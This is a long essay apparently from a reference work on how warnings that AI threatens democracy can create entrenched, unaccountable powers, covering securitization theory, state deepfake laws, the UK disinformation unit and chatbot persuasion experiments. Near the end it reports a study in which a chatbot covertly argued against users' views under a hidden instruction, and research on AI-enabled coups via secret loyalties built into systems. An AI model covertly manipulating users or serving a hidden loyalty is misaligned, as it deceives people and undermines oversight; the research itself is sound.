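# How framing AI as a threat to democracy can entrench unaccountable authority

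## The argument in brief and the terms it uses

Researchers, officials, campaigners and the heads of AI companies have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) endangers democracy. Some are concerned about faked recordings of candidates, and others about systems that no government could control. Legislatures, presidents and ministers create new powers in response to these warnings. Critics of those powers worry that even if a warning is correct, the authority created in response may outgrow its purpose and answer to nobody, which would also damage democracy.

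Vermont adopted a labelling rule in response to the fear that fakes will mislead voters. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2026), signed in March, applies in the 90 days before an election. Anyone who knowingly distributes a deceptive AI-made image, recording or video of a candidate in that period must attach a sentence explaining that it "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur". Satire needs no label, the ordinary fine is at most $1,000, and courts hear the disputes. By June 2026 more than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media that apply to political advertising, and labelling requirements were the most common kind, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

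The British government has responded very differently to a broader version of the same fear. Its Counter Disinformation Unit looked for false stories spreading online around elections, the pandemic, a climate summit and the war in Ukraine, and urged social media companies to remove posts that broke the companies' own rules. The unit dealt with disinformation whether or not AI had produced it, and it relied on persuasion. But it worked largely out of public view and carried on from one event to the next. In *Trusted voices* (2024), a House of Commons committee said it was concerned about the unit's "lack of transparency and accountability" and asked for an independent review. The minister Paul Scully had told the committee that the unit studied trends and did not monitor individual accounts. He may well have been right, but people outside government had little means of checking.

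Vermont's act also has no expiry date, but this troubles few people because anyone can read the act, a judge can strike it down and the next legislature can repeal it. An open-ended power is worrying when it lacks those checks.

### Five premises and a conclusion

The argument that a warning about AI can do this kind of harm runs as follows.

1. Influential speakers present AI as so grave a danger to democracy that ordinary procedure is too slow.
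2. Those whose consent matters, such as legislators, judges or voters, accept this.
3. The power they grant is wider than the danger named, or its holder later uses it beyond that danger.
4. The power outlasts the danger.
5. Nobody can make the holder explain the power's use, correct it or give it up.

Therefore the framing has entrenched unaccountable authority.

The argument begins with what security scholars call securitization, in which an audience accepts that an issue threatens survival and the issue leaves ordinary politics. The rest of the argument concerns what whoever gains power this way does with it afterwards. A winter 2025 essay in the British magazine New Humanist summarized the argument as "Panics fade, but laws linger", referring to fears of human extinction. The US Senate Commerce Committee has published a partisan version, warning Congress that new AI agencies could follow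 the same path as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which the committee accuses of having become a censor.

The argument claims only that this can happen. One well-documented case in which all five premises hold would establish it. Many cases in which some premise fails would suggest that the outcome is rare, but would not refute the claim. However, all five premises could also be true of a power that politicians wanted anyway, with AI as an excuse. To blame the framing, a critic has to show that the people whose consent mattered would have refused, or granted less, without it.

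Any of the premises can fail. Alarming language, for example, need not come with a demand for exceptional measures. "The stakes are existential," writes Shlomit Wagman in *Weaponized AI*, a commentary for Harvard's Ash Center on deepfakes, election interference and cyberattacks. Yet she proposes remedies that a legislature could adopt at its usual pace: international standards with outside audits, incentives for safety research, and public education. She leaves open whether further regulation is necessary.

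Sometimes the people whose consent is needed refuse to give it. Early in 2026, allies of President Trump circulated a 17-page draft order that would have declared a national emergency around the midterm elections, citing foreign interference rather than AI. PBS News reported in *Trump says he's not mulling a draft executive order to seize control* (2026) that Trump said he was not considering it.

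California gave itself too much power over election deepfakes, and a court took that power away. The state's law, AB 2839, spared satire only if it carried a label as large as the largest text on the screen, as Judge John Mendez noted in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). Mendez accepted that deepfakes pose significant risks, but he called most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" in an order quoted in Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2025) permanently barred the state from enforcing it. The same litigation also overturned a companion law that required large platforms to block political deepfakes, and the National Law Review reports that an appeal over the companion law is pending. Vermont's lawmakers had a copy of *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025)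 in the file on their own bill. Their act exempts satire outright, though it is unclear whether the ruling influenced them.

Court review has its own limits, because it is a check only for people who sue promptly. A federal judge struck down Hawaii's election-deepfake law in January 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Ten days later, an appeals court left Minnesota's in force while a lawsuit proceeds, because the legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026).

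Whether a power has outlasted its danger is the hardest of the five to settle. In September 2018 Trump declared a national emergency over foreign interference in American elections, which allows the government to freeze the property of those responsible. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, from December 2024, describes officials using this power to sanction a Moscow organisation for producing false stories with generative AI and spreading them through at least 100 websites. In August 2026 Trump extended the emergency for another year in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Foreign Interference*. Eight years is a long time for an emergency, but if foreign governments are still interfering, as the White House maintains, the power has not outlasted its danger. The president also has to renew it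 each year in a public notice.

AI makes this harder still, because nobody expects the technology to go away. If the danger is permanent, a power created to counter it cannot outlast it, so the fourth premise is never true. The objection to a standing power must then rest on how broad the power is and whether anyone can check its holder.

### Mandate, accountability and entrenchment

A mandate is the purposes and powers formally given to an institution. Mandate expansion is growth in the institution's targets, tools or duration beyond the mandate's original stated purpose. Vermont's labelling rule would expand in its targets if prosecutors applied it to videos about vaccines, in its tools if they could order a video's removal, and in its duration if the 90 days became the whole year. A legislature can openly vote for such changes and may have good reasons to. Expansion is more worrying when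 it needs no vote. The British unit took the name National Security Online Information Team in October 2023. In an answer printed in Parallel Parliament's *National Security Online Information Team* (2025), a minister said the new name better reflected a "revised remit and function".

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the word's common use as loose praise for openness or good behaviour, and an observer can check whether a relationship meets it. Bovens insists that consequences be possible, even if the forum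 never punishes anyone, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences may also come through another body. For example, an ombudsman who cannot impose a penalty can still expose a failing that parliament then makes a minister put right.

Under this definition, publishing documents does not by itself count as accountability, because there may be no particular body examining them. Consulting interested groups before a decision does not count either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

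The British unit was partly accountable by this test, because a minister answered the committee's questions and the committee passed judgment. But the members had limited information, and their verdict had limited consequences. In February 2024, a member of the House of Lords asked why the government would not let the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies and can see secret material, oversee the unit as well (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

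How broad a power is and how well others can check it are separate matters. Under Vermont's act, prosecutors who have reason to suspect a violation may inspect any relevant books and records, demand written answers under oath and summon witnesses. But they must serve notice on the person concerned, and anyone aggrieved by the investigation can go to the Superior Court, which must hear such cases ahead of most others.

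The US government's power to label certain frontier AI models is an example of a power that is narrow and hard to challenge. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Because the most capable models change, a rule for frontier models covers different systems from one year to the next.

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It concerns AI's usefulness for hacking and does not address elections. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The label itself places no obligations on a company. The order rules out compulsory licensing, and developers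 choose whether to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners. But a developer that thinks the label is wrong cannot inspect the test and may never learn the result. A standard clause also prevents anyone from suing on the basis of the order.

In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy group, wrote, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) point out that keeping the test secret may allow the government to widen or narrow its review without telling the public. There is a decent reason to keep it secret, since publishing a test of hacking skill could help hackers. And as long as the label has no binding effects, a wrong one does little harm. That would change if Congress or a later president attached duties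 to the label, because the NSA would then decide who bears those duties, and those it chose could not contest the test.

A power is entrenched when ending or narrowing it is harder than granting it was. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) starts from the broader idea that political change has become harder than it otherwise would be, and distinguishes two forms of entrenchment. Formal entrenchment uses legal rules, such as a supermajority requirement for repeal. Functional entrenchment works through politics. No legal barrier protects Social Security, the American public pension, but the programme created and mobilised its own defenders, as President Franklin Roosevelt intended. An AI agency might become entrenched in the same way if large developers came to value its approval as a barrier against smaller rivals.

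Executive Order 14409 shows why entrenchment and unaccountability need separate names. The order has no end date and gives a labelled company no forum to contest the label, but any later president can revoke it with a signature. The European Union's AI Act is roughly the opposite. The *New Humanist* essay credits it with parliamentary consent, clear rules and a right to complain, but faults it for having periodic reviews and no sunset clause, which would make the law expire unless legislators renewed it. Entrenchment is not always a fault. Constitutions entrench basic rights on purpose, and most people are glad of it. The five-premise argument objects to power that is both hard to remove and held by someone nobody can question.

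### Three meanings of "AI threatens democracy"

People use the phrase "AI is a threat to democracy" for three different claims. A speaker who switches between them without saying so can use the urgency of one claim to justify a power suited to another.

The most familiar claim is that AI makes it cheap to deceive voters with fakes and to persuade them in large numbers. The natural remedies are labels, duties for platforms and sanctions on foreign propagandists, which give power to election officials, prosecutors, sanctions offices and the platforms themselves. The particular danger is that these officials and companies end up judging political speech, some of it about the government the officials serve.

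Other writers who call AI a threat to democracy mean that it concentrates power. *Guarding Democracy in the Age of AI*, a post by Kalniņa and Noyes for Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, summarises the scholars Allen and Weyl, who fear that a small group of technology experts or financial institutions will make decisions with minimal oversight. The remedies would be competition law, disclosure duties and limits on the government's own use of AI, applied by competition authorities, courts and parliaments. Some remedies for the other two claims are hard to reconcile with this one, because an agency with authority over every powerful model would itself be a concentration of power.

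The third claim is that humans may lose control of AI systems, in which case elections would no longer decide much. In a paper that the *New Humanist* essay discusses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with colleagues, call for expert agencies "with the authority to act swiftly" to scrutinize the few most powerful systems. The remedies range from safety tests to an order to stop training a model, and a technical or national security agency would probably hold these powers. If the danger is real, speed matters most here, because a mistake might be impossible to undo, but outside checks are also at their weakest. A judge can decide whether a campaign video deceives, but few could tell whether a model in training was dangerous. Much of the evidence would also be secret, so the agency would be hard to question even if everyone in it acted in good faith.

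## Securitization: how an issue is moved out of ordinary politics

The first two of the five premises are that speakers present AI as a mortal danger to democracy and that the people whose consent matters agree. Both come from securitization theory in international relations, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, known as the Copenhagen School, put in its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). The book argues that something becomes a security problem through what people say about it and what others accept, and it treats the size of the danger as a separate matter.

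Wæver had worked out the core of the idea a few years earlier. *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) starts from the speech act, a term from the philosophy of language for an utterance that performs an action, such as making a promise or naming a ship. An official who calls a development a matter of security claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it.

The 1998 theory has five parts. A securitizing actor, often a minister but possibly a scientist or a company head, makes the claim. The referent object is what the actor says must survive. The existential threat is whatever could destroy it. The audience is the group whose acceptance the actor needs. The extraordinary measures are the steps the actor wants to take beyond ordinary politics, such as secrecy, rule by decree or limits on rights.

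Appeals to survival matter in securitization because most political claims have to compete with one another. A government cannot spend the same money on hospitals and roads. Someone who says that the state itself may fall is asking for priority over other claims, since if the state falls there will be no budget to divide.

An actor who makes such a claim has made a securitizing move, but securitization happens only if the audience accepts the claim. Wæver's example of a failure is the collapse of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades their leaders had met dissent by declaring that the survival of the system was at stake, and the party elite had complied. By 1989 the elite had lost confidence in itself, and nobody would call it to order. The audience that mattered was inside the ruling party, so the audience is not always the public.

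An audience may accept that an issue is a threat without any action following. *Symposium introduction*, the security scholar Rita Floyd's summary of her book on the ethics of securitization, concentrates on cases where someone then uses measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable. The five-premise argument requires only that the power be granted, because a power that nobody has yet used can still outlast the danger it was granted to address.

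### A worked example

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay about the coming of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) cites it as a case of securitization on behalf of a nation.

Aschenbrenner is the securitizing actor. He held no office, and his authority came from having worked inside a leading laboratory. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that he may have interests of his own, since he also founded an AI investment firm. The referent object is the "free world", represented by the United States. The threat is that China might build superintelligence first. The audience is the officials and legislators who could act on the warning. The extraordinary measure is a government project to build the technology, comparable to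 the Manhattan Project, the secret Second World War program that produced the first atomic bombs.

Later in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up work on artificial general intelligence. Part of the audience had evidently accepted the idea, whether or not the essay influenced them. But the commission had no power to fund the programme or suspend any rules for it. The move would have fully succeeded only if Congress or the president had set up the programme and exempted it from normal scrutiny.

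Democracy is an unusual thing to protect with extraordinary measures, because it consists partly of the procedures those measures set aside, such as open debate, laws that bind the government, and elections that can remove it. Suspending debate to deal with a flood does not weaken the flood defences, but a secret superintelligence programme would leave voters unable to judge what might be the most important thing their government was doing. A lockdown also damages some people's health while protecting other people's, but that damage is a side effect that a health ministry can try to keep small. When an official bypasses the legislature to protect democracy, the bypass itself damages democracy.

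Protective measures are not always self-defeating. A government that postpones a vote for two weeks after hackers destroy the electoral roll harms the election a little in order to save it. The test is whether the measure does less harm to democracy than the threat would have done. This is hard to judge, because the harm from the threat is a forecast and the harm from the measure may take years to appear. The officials who judge it are also usually the ones who gain power from the measure.

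People who speak of protecting democracy do not all mean to protect the same thing. Aschenbrenner's "free world" is a group of countries competing with China. An official could defend that group energetically and do nothing for free elections at home.

### Regulation, exaggeration and lies

A strict law on a dangerous product is ordinary politics, not securitization. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of AI models above a certain threshold to report on their training and their test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard this as ordinary politics, since drug makers and aircraft manufacturers have long had similar duties. They think a government would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above some level of capability.

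Securitization also differs from exaggeration. A police chief may exaggerate the danger of online fraud to win a larger budget without claiming that anything's survival is at stake or asking to skip any procedure. Securitization differs from lying because it depends on what the audience accepts rather than what the speaker believes, so it can happen however true or sincere the claim is.

Calling a warning about AI a securitizing move is not an argument against it, because the label leaves open whether the warning is true. A government that correctly tells its people that a deadly new virus is spreading, and then closes the borders by decree, has securitized the virus with a true warning. The American and British governments justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by weapons of mass destruction that inspectors never found, and enough of their audience accepted the claim. Many false alarms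 fail, and so do some true warnings. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that attempts to get states to treat a danger to all humanity as an emergency have failed mainly because the great powers put their rivalry first.

### Security without speeches

Didier Bigo and other scholars of the Paris School doubt that speeches matter so much. They argue that police officers, border guards, intelligence analysts and private contractors make security through their daily work. These professionals build databases, sort people by risk, swap methods, and use the authority they earned against one target when they turn to the next. A system for tracking terrorists can end up tracking migrants without any minister announcing a new threat. In the journal *Foucault Studies*, Bigo describes policies of fear that work through suspicion of particular categories of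 people and official lists of "persons of interest". He thinks the categories are growing to include everyone.

The legal scholar Fiona de Londras, in a reply to Floyd, describes a case with elements of both accounts. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council adopted a resolution requiring every member state to change its criminal law to disrupt and punish the financing of terrorism. This was a classic securitizing move, and nearly every state reported on its progress within a few months. But the Council intended the legal changes to be permanent. The UN set up a committee, a directorate and an office for counter-terrorism around them, some with time-limited mandates that it always renews. De Londras doubts that "emergency" is the right word, because the measures have become an ordinary way of governing.

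A researcher on AI policy who followed the Copenhagen School would read speeches, emergency declarations and voting records, looking for the moment when someone said that democracy might not survive and others agreed. One who followed Bigo would ask for procurement contracts, staff transfers, watchlists and the thresholds in testing software. The first researcher might hardly notice the British Counter Disinformation Unit, but its quiet shift from one event to the next would be close to a textbook case for Bigo. He would also be interested in the NSA's classified test for frontier models, because it lets analysts routinely decide which companies the government watches.

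If Bigo is right about a particular power, critics are wrong to blame AI warnings for it, because the power would have grown without them. But his account makes it hard to say what doesn't count as a security practice. If every database counts, the term no longer separates dangerous powers from routine office work. *From Securitization to Securitism* (Śliwiński, 2026) goes further, describing a permanent state of managed insecurity sustained by bureaucracies, technology companies and AI surveillance, but the article is closer to polemic than to a test of the idea.

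### Threat framing and risk framing

Speakers can present AI as a security matter by framing it as a threat or as a risk. Those who frame it as a threat describe an imminent danger to survival, usually posed by an enemy, and call for exceptional measures. Those who frame it as a risk describe possible harms and call for ordinary, continuing rules to manage them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, adapting a scheme by Mark Rhinard and colleagues, compare both framings with normal politics.

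| | Threat framing | Risk framing | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm that could destroy something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that government can measure and adjust |
| What the speaker asks for | Defence against an outside danger | Better governance and more resilience | The best balance with other goods |
| What this can justify | Secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautions and safety margins | Trade-offs |

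They then looked for these framings in 25 American "speech acts", meaning reports, orders, statements and articles from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times, partly because "risk" is the more common code. Even after adjusting for this, "regulation" appeared with "risk" about three times as often as with "threat", while "security" was almost twice as likely to appear with "threat" as with "risk".

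The sharpest contrast is between Biden's 2023 order and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. "Regulation" made up 20.32% of all codings in the order and 3.34% in the report, while "militarization" made up 1.60% and 10.67%. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted 696 references to China in the report. They attribute the difference largely to the institutions' different purposes. They also found that the threat-framed documents came mostly from Trump's first term and the risk-framed ones mostly from Biden's, but they had too few texts to tell whether the president's politics made the difference.

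Scientists and technical organisations more often named humanity as what was in danger, which the theory's founders call macrosecuritization. Here too, the stakes did not determine the remedy. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as a threat framing. The scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety also spoke of existential risks but asked for joint research and prudent international governance, which the two researchers class as a risk framing.

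Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that governments should manage AI as a risk and, in the long run, make it part of conventional policy. They think this would make cooperation between states easier and avoid a permanent sense of crisis. They see some good in national alarm, because a state that makes its AI companies guard against biological weapons for its own sake also protects its neighbours. But a state that fears a rival's lead might cut corners on safety or even attack the rival's data centres.

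Their recommendation draws more on earlier writing about securitization than on their own word counts, which cannot show that risk-framed policies work better. They also concede that risk framing can make insecurity seem permanent and encourage people to police themselves. Risk framing may also entrench authority, because an emergency at least implies an end, whereas officials can go on managing a risk indefinitely. The resulting powers may be milder but harder to remove.

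Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compare official AI policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China, dated 2023 to 2025. They linked words that appeared within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict, then identified the words most strongly linked to "safety". These were "health" in the EU texts and "robustness" and "reliability" in the American ones. In the Chinese texts, the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most strongly linked to "stability". Guo and Zhang infer that the EU treats AI as a product that officials must certify, the United States as a system that engineers can improve, and China as infrastructure that must not upset the social order. Governments that sign a joint statement on AI safety may therefore agree on little more than its wording.

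The evidence is strongest for the EU, where "health" appeared in 975 of the 15-word windows of text that the researchers examined, and 715 of those also contained "safety". In the American texts, "robustness" appeared in only 15 windows, as did "reliability". A single use of a word would produce that number as the window slides past it, so one passage in one document may account for the main American result. The Chinese link is somewhat firmer, but it seems to rest on only nine or ten uses of "stability". Guo and Zhang also caution that policy texts set out an ideal and that officials may enforce something else.

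Counting words can show which framing an institution favours and, with enough texts, could show how that changes. It is poor at distinguishing writers who assert a danger from those who deny it. The American material includes an article whose title tells readers not to call AI an existential threat, which a simple count would record as another mention of the phrase. Counting also can't show whether anyone was persuaded, so neither study can distinguish a securitizing move from a successful securitization. Survey experiments and voting records come closer to measuring persuasion. Bigo would add that the important practices may produce little text to count.

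### Is the theory biased against security?

Critics of the theory say, with some justification, that its users treat every alarm as a trick. The criminologist Ian Loader, who also replied to Floyd, compares research on securitization with research on moral panics, in which sociologists have generally assumed that the public overreacted and seldom asked whether a strong reaction was right. The theory's origins may have encouraged this suspicion. According to *Securitization Forum*, a discussion on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, the theory began with the contest over security in Eastern Europe in the 1980s and was meant as a tool for contesting security itself. Scholars who have that history in mind may be too quick to suspect a health minister of having the same motives as a communist party secretary.

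Claudia Aradau is the firmest critic of securitization, arguing that it necessarily rushes decisions and turns some people into enemies. Roe (2012), in *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?*, replies that she mistakes one disputed version of the concept for its essence. That version owes much to the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined politics by the distinction between friend and enemy. In his later reply to Floyd, Roe adds that parliaments often stay involved in an emergency, because they pass the emergency laws, and that people can respond to a danger without treating anyone as an enemy to be defeated. Faced with a wave of burglaries by bored young people, a town can jail the burglars, fit alarms, or open youth centres that lead to jobs. With election fakes, the equivalents would be sanctions on the propagandists, labels on the videos, and efforts to reduce the distrust that makes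 voters ready to believe the fakes.

Floyd asks when securitization is morally permissible and borrows the form of her answer from just war theory. Before anyone resorts to securitization, there must be a real threat to the survival or essential character of something that deserves protection because it serves basic human needs. The actor must sincerely intend to protect it. The expected good must outweigh the expected harm, and securitization must have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

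Once in force, the measures must also address only the threat that prompted them, respect certain human rights, and aim to cause as little harm as possible. They must do less harm to the referent object than dropping them would, which is the condition that matters most when the referent object is democracy. Once the threat has gone, those in charge must end the measures, ideally with a public declaration, and try to prevent a relapse. If the securitization was unjust from the start, they must end it at once. Meeting the conditions for starting securitization only makes it permissible. In *When is securitization morally required*, Floyd argues that it can become a duty only if it is also the last resort.

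On these terms, supporters of a Manhattan Project for AI would have to show that it would protect the democracies better than a milder course, such as security rules for private laboratories, and that its secrecy would preserve more self-government than it took away. Floyd's conditions allow that they might succeed, so the charge of bias does not apply to her version of the theory, although she expects few real cases to pass.

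Loader doubts that officials would ever apply the conditions, because weighing evidence takes time and a securitizing actor insists there is no time. He is also surprised that the conditions don't include acceptance by the audience. The conditions are written for exceptional measures, and de Londras points out that permanent counter-terrorism law may escape them because it no longer looks exceptional. An AI power that began as an emergency measure and became routine could escape them in the same way.

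Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde see securitization as a failure to deal with an issue through normal politics. Other things being equal, they prefer desecuritization, the return of an issue to ordinary debate. Wæver gives several reasons. People in power can easily use the language of security for their own ends and then change the rules on their opponents at will. The word "security" also brings the habits of national defence, in which the state takes charge and people look for an enemy. Those habits poorly suit a problem such as pollution, which nobody intends. Invoking security also turns one issue into a test of survival, which pushes other values aside and makes defeat more damaging.

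Wæver also thinks it is a mistake to want as much security as possible. People who speak of being secure still have in mind a threat and some defence against it. They are better off when they no longer see the matter as one of security. He sums up the aim as "less security, more politics". During the Cold War, West German leaders pursued a similar aim by reassuring the Eastern governments, which left those governments with fewer excuses for repression. Wæver thinks this helped soften them before 1989, though it did not bring them down by itself.

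This preference assumes that normal politics works. The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale, in her reply to Floyd, argues that it has repeatedly failed African Americans facing racist violence. In her account, the civil rights movement won laws such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964 through civil disobedience, protest and some violence rather than regular democratic processes. Loader asks what ordinary democratic politics would need to resist securitization. For AI, part of the answer would be legislatures that can pass a law before the technology changes. Where they cannot, officials will have some grounds for saying that normal procedure is too slow.

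## How strong the threat is, and what warnings do to public opinion

Whether ordinary procedure is too slow for AI depends on how grave the danger is, and some dangers are much easier to measure than others. Researchers have counted faked recordings in election campaigns and run large experiments with chatbots that argue about politics. Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI would help a small group take over a government, so writers who fear a takeover base their arguments on how governments work and what AI can already do.

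### Faked recordings in campaigns

The 2024 elections produced fewer harmful fakes than many people had predicted. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed all 78 election deepfakes that the magazine WIRED had collected from around the world that year. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and estimated that people could have made content similar to the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. A security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI fakes or disinformation during Britain's 2024 general election.

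These counts include only the fakes that somebody noticed and recorded, and they do not measure influence. AI video has also improved a good deal since then. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025) regard the early fears of widespread harm from deepfakes as overstated, but they also describe the evidence on actual influence as scarce. That scarcity is a reason to doubt confident claims in either direction.

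Research on older kinds of online falsehood has reached similar conclusions. *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, by the political scientists Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch, reviews this research. In the few studies that measured reach, false news sites had a limited audience and made up a very small share of what people read and watched. But these findings are averages and describe ordinary citizens. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that falsehoods may matter far more in fringe groups, in countries with weak news media, and in places such as Taiwan that face sustained foreign campaigns. A convincing fake just before a close vote could also do damage that averages would not show.

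### Chatbots that argue about politics

The evidence that AI can change minds is much stronger. Two months before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans to rate their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale. Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one candidate, chosen at random, and rated their preference again. The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

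*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. The chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. When Lin's team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles around their 2025 elections, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in *Nature*, reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

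*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of experiments on what makes chatbots persuasive. British adults held more than 91,000 conversations with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, the chatbots shifted opinion by 9.4 points out of 100. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

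Chatbots persuaded people mainly by packing their messages with factual claims. In the most persuasive combination, a chatbot made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Using personal information about the user, which many people fear most, never added more than one point. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. A government that controlled only the few largest AI companies would therefore miss many possible persuaders.

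Earlier research had found older AI models about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that recent models changed opinions more than the advertisements did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further. When the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, it led by 4.1 points. The AI had averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54, and its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person.

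Chatbots can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations of about seven minutes raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The chatbot versions that changed the most minds did not gather the most signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A campaign might therefore gain more by using chatbots to mobilize its supporters than to persuade its opponents.

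All these experiments paid people to take part in a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

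The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Another group used the ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden instruction would have shifted about 1 voter in 100, and the open conversation about 21 in 100.

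Hidden persuasion did little partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the platform. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject saw more arguments but were no more persuaded. Users of the persuasive version were also more likely than users of the ordinary version to call the assistant biased, and less inclined to keep using it. Politics is also a rare subject in ordinary use. In the last week of September 2026, with midterm elections approaching, elections and voting accounted for about 0.51% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

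Velez and colleagues caution that the effect could be larger or smaller outside their study. They gave the chatbot a restrained instruction and no special training for persuasion, so a determined company might achieve more. But they chose an issue on which few Americans hold firm views and paid people to use the assistant, so persuasion might be harder under ordinary conditions. They also note that a tiny shift could decide a close election, and that opportunities to persuade may grow as people rely on chatbots in more parts of their lives.

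This experiment is the most relevant of these to claims of an emergency. A company that wanted to swing an election through its chatbot would probably have to persuade users openly, which is easier to regulate than hidden persuasion and more likely to drive customers away. Auditors could detect a hidden instruction by asking the chatbot the same questions over time and comparing its answers. A legislature could require such audits at its usual pace. The case for acting faster depends on how quickly chatbots are becoming more persuasive and people are coming to rely on them every day. The growth in persuasiveness, at least, is well documented.

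### Power in fewer hands

A small group trying to seize a state has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could replace doubtful staff with systems that obey only the leader. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into a system that an army or ministry later adopts, or a few people could keep the strongest AI abilities, such as hacking and weapons design, to themselves. The plotters could be heads of government, generals or company executives.

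In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and former Justice Department lawyer, argues that American presidents have been held back less by the Constitution than by the practical difficulty of running a government of nearly three million employees. He names five ways AI could remove that difficulty, and his argument does not depend on a coup.

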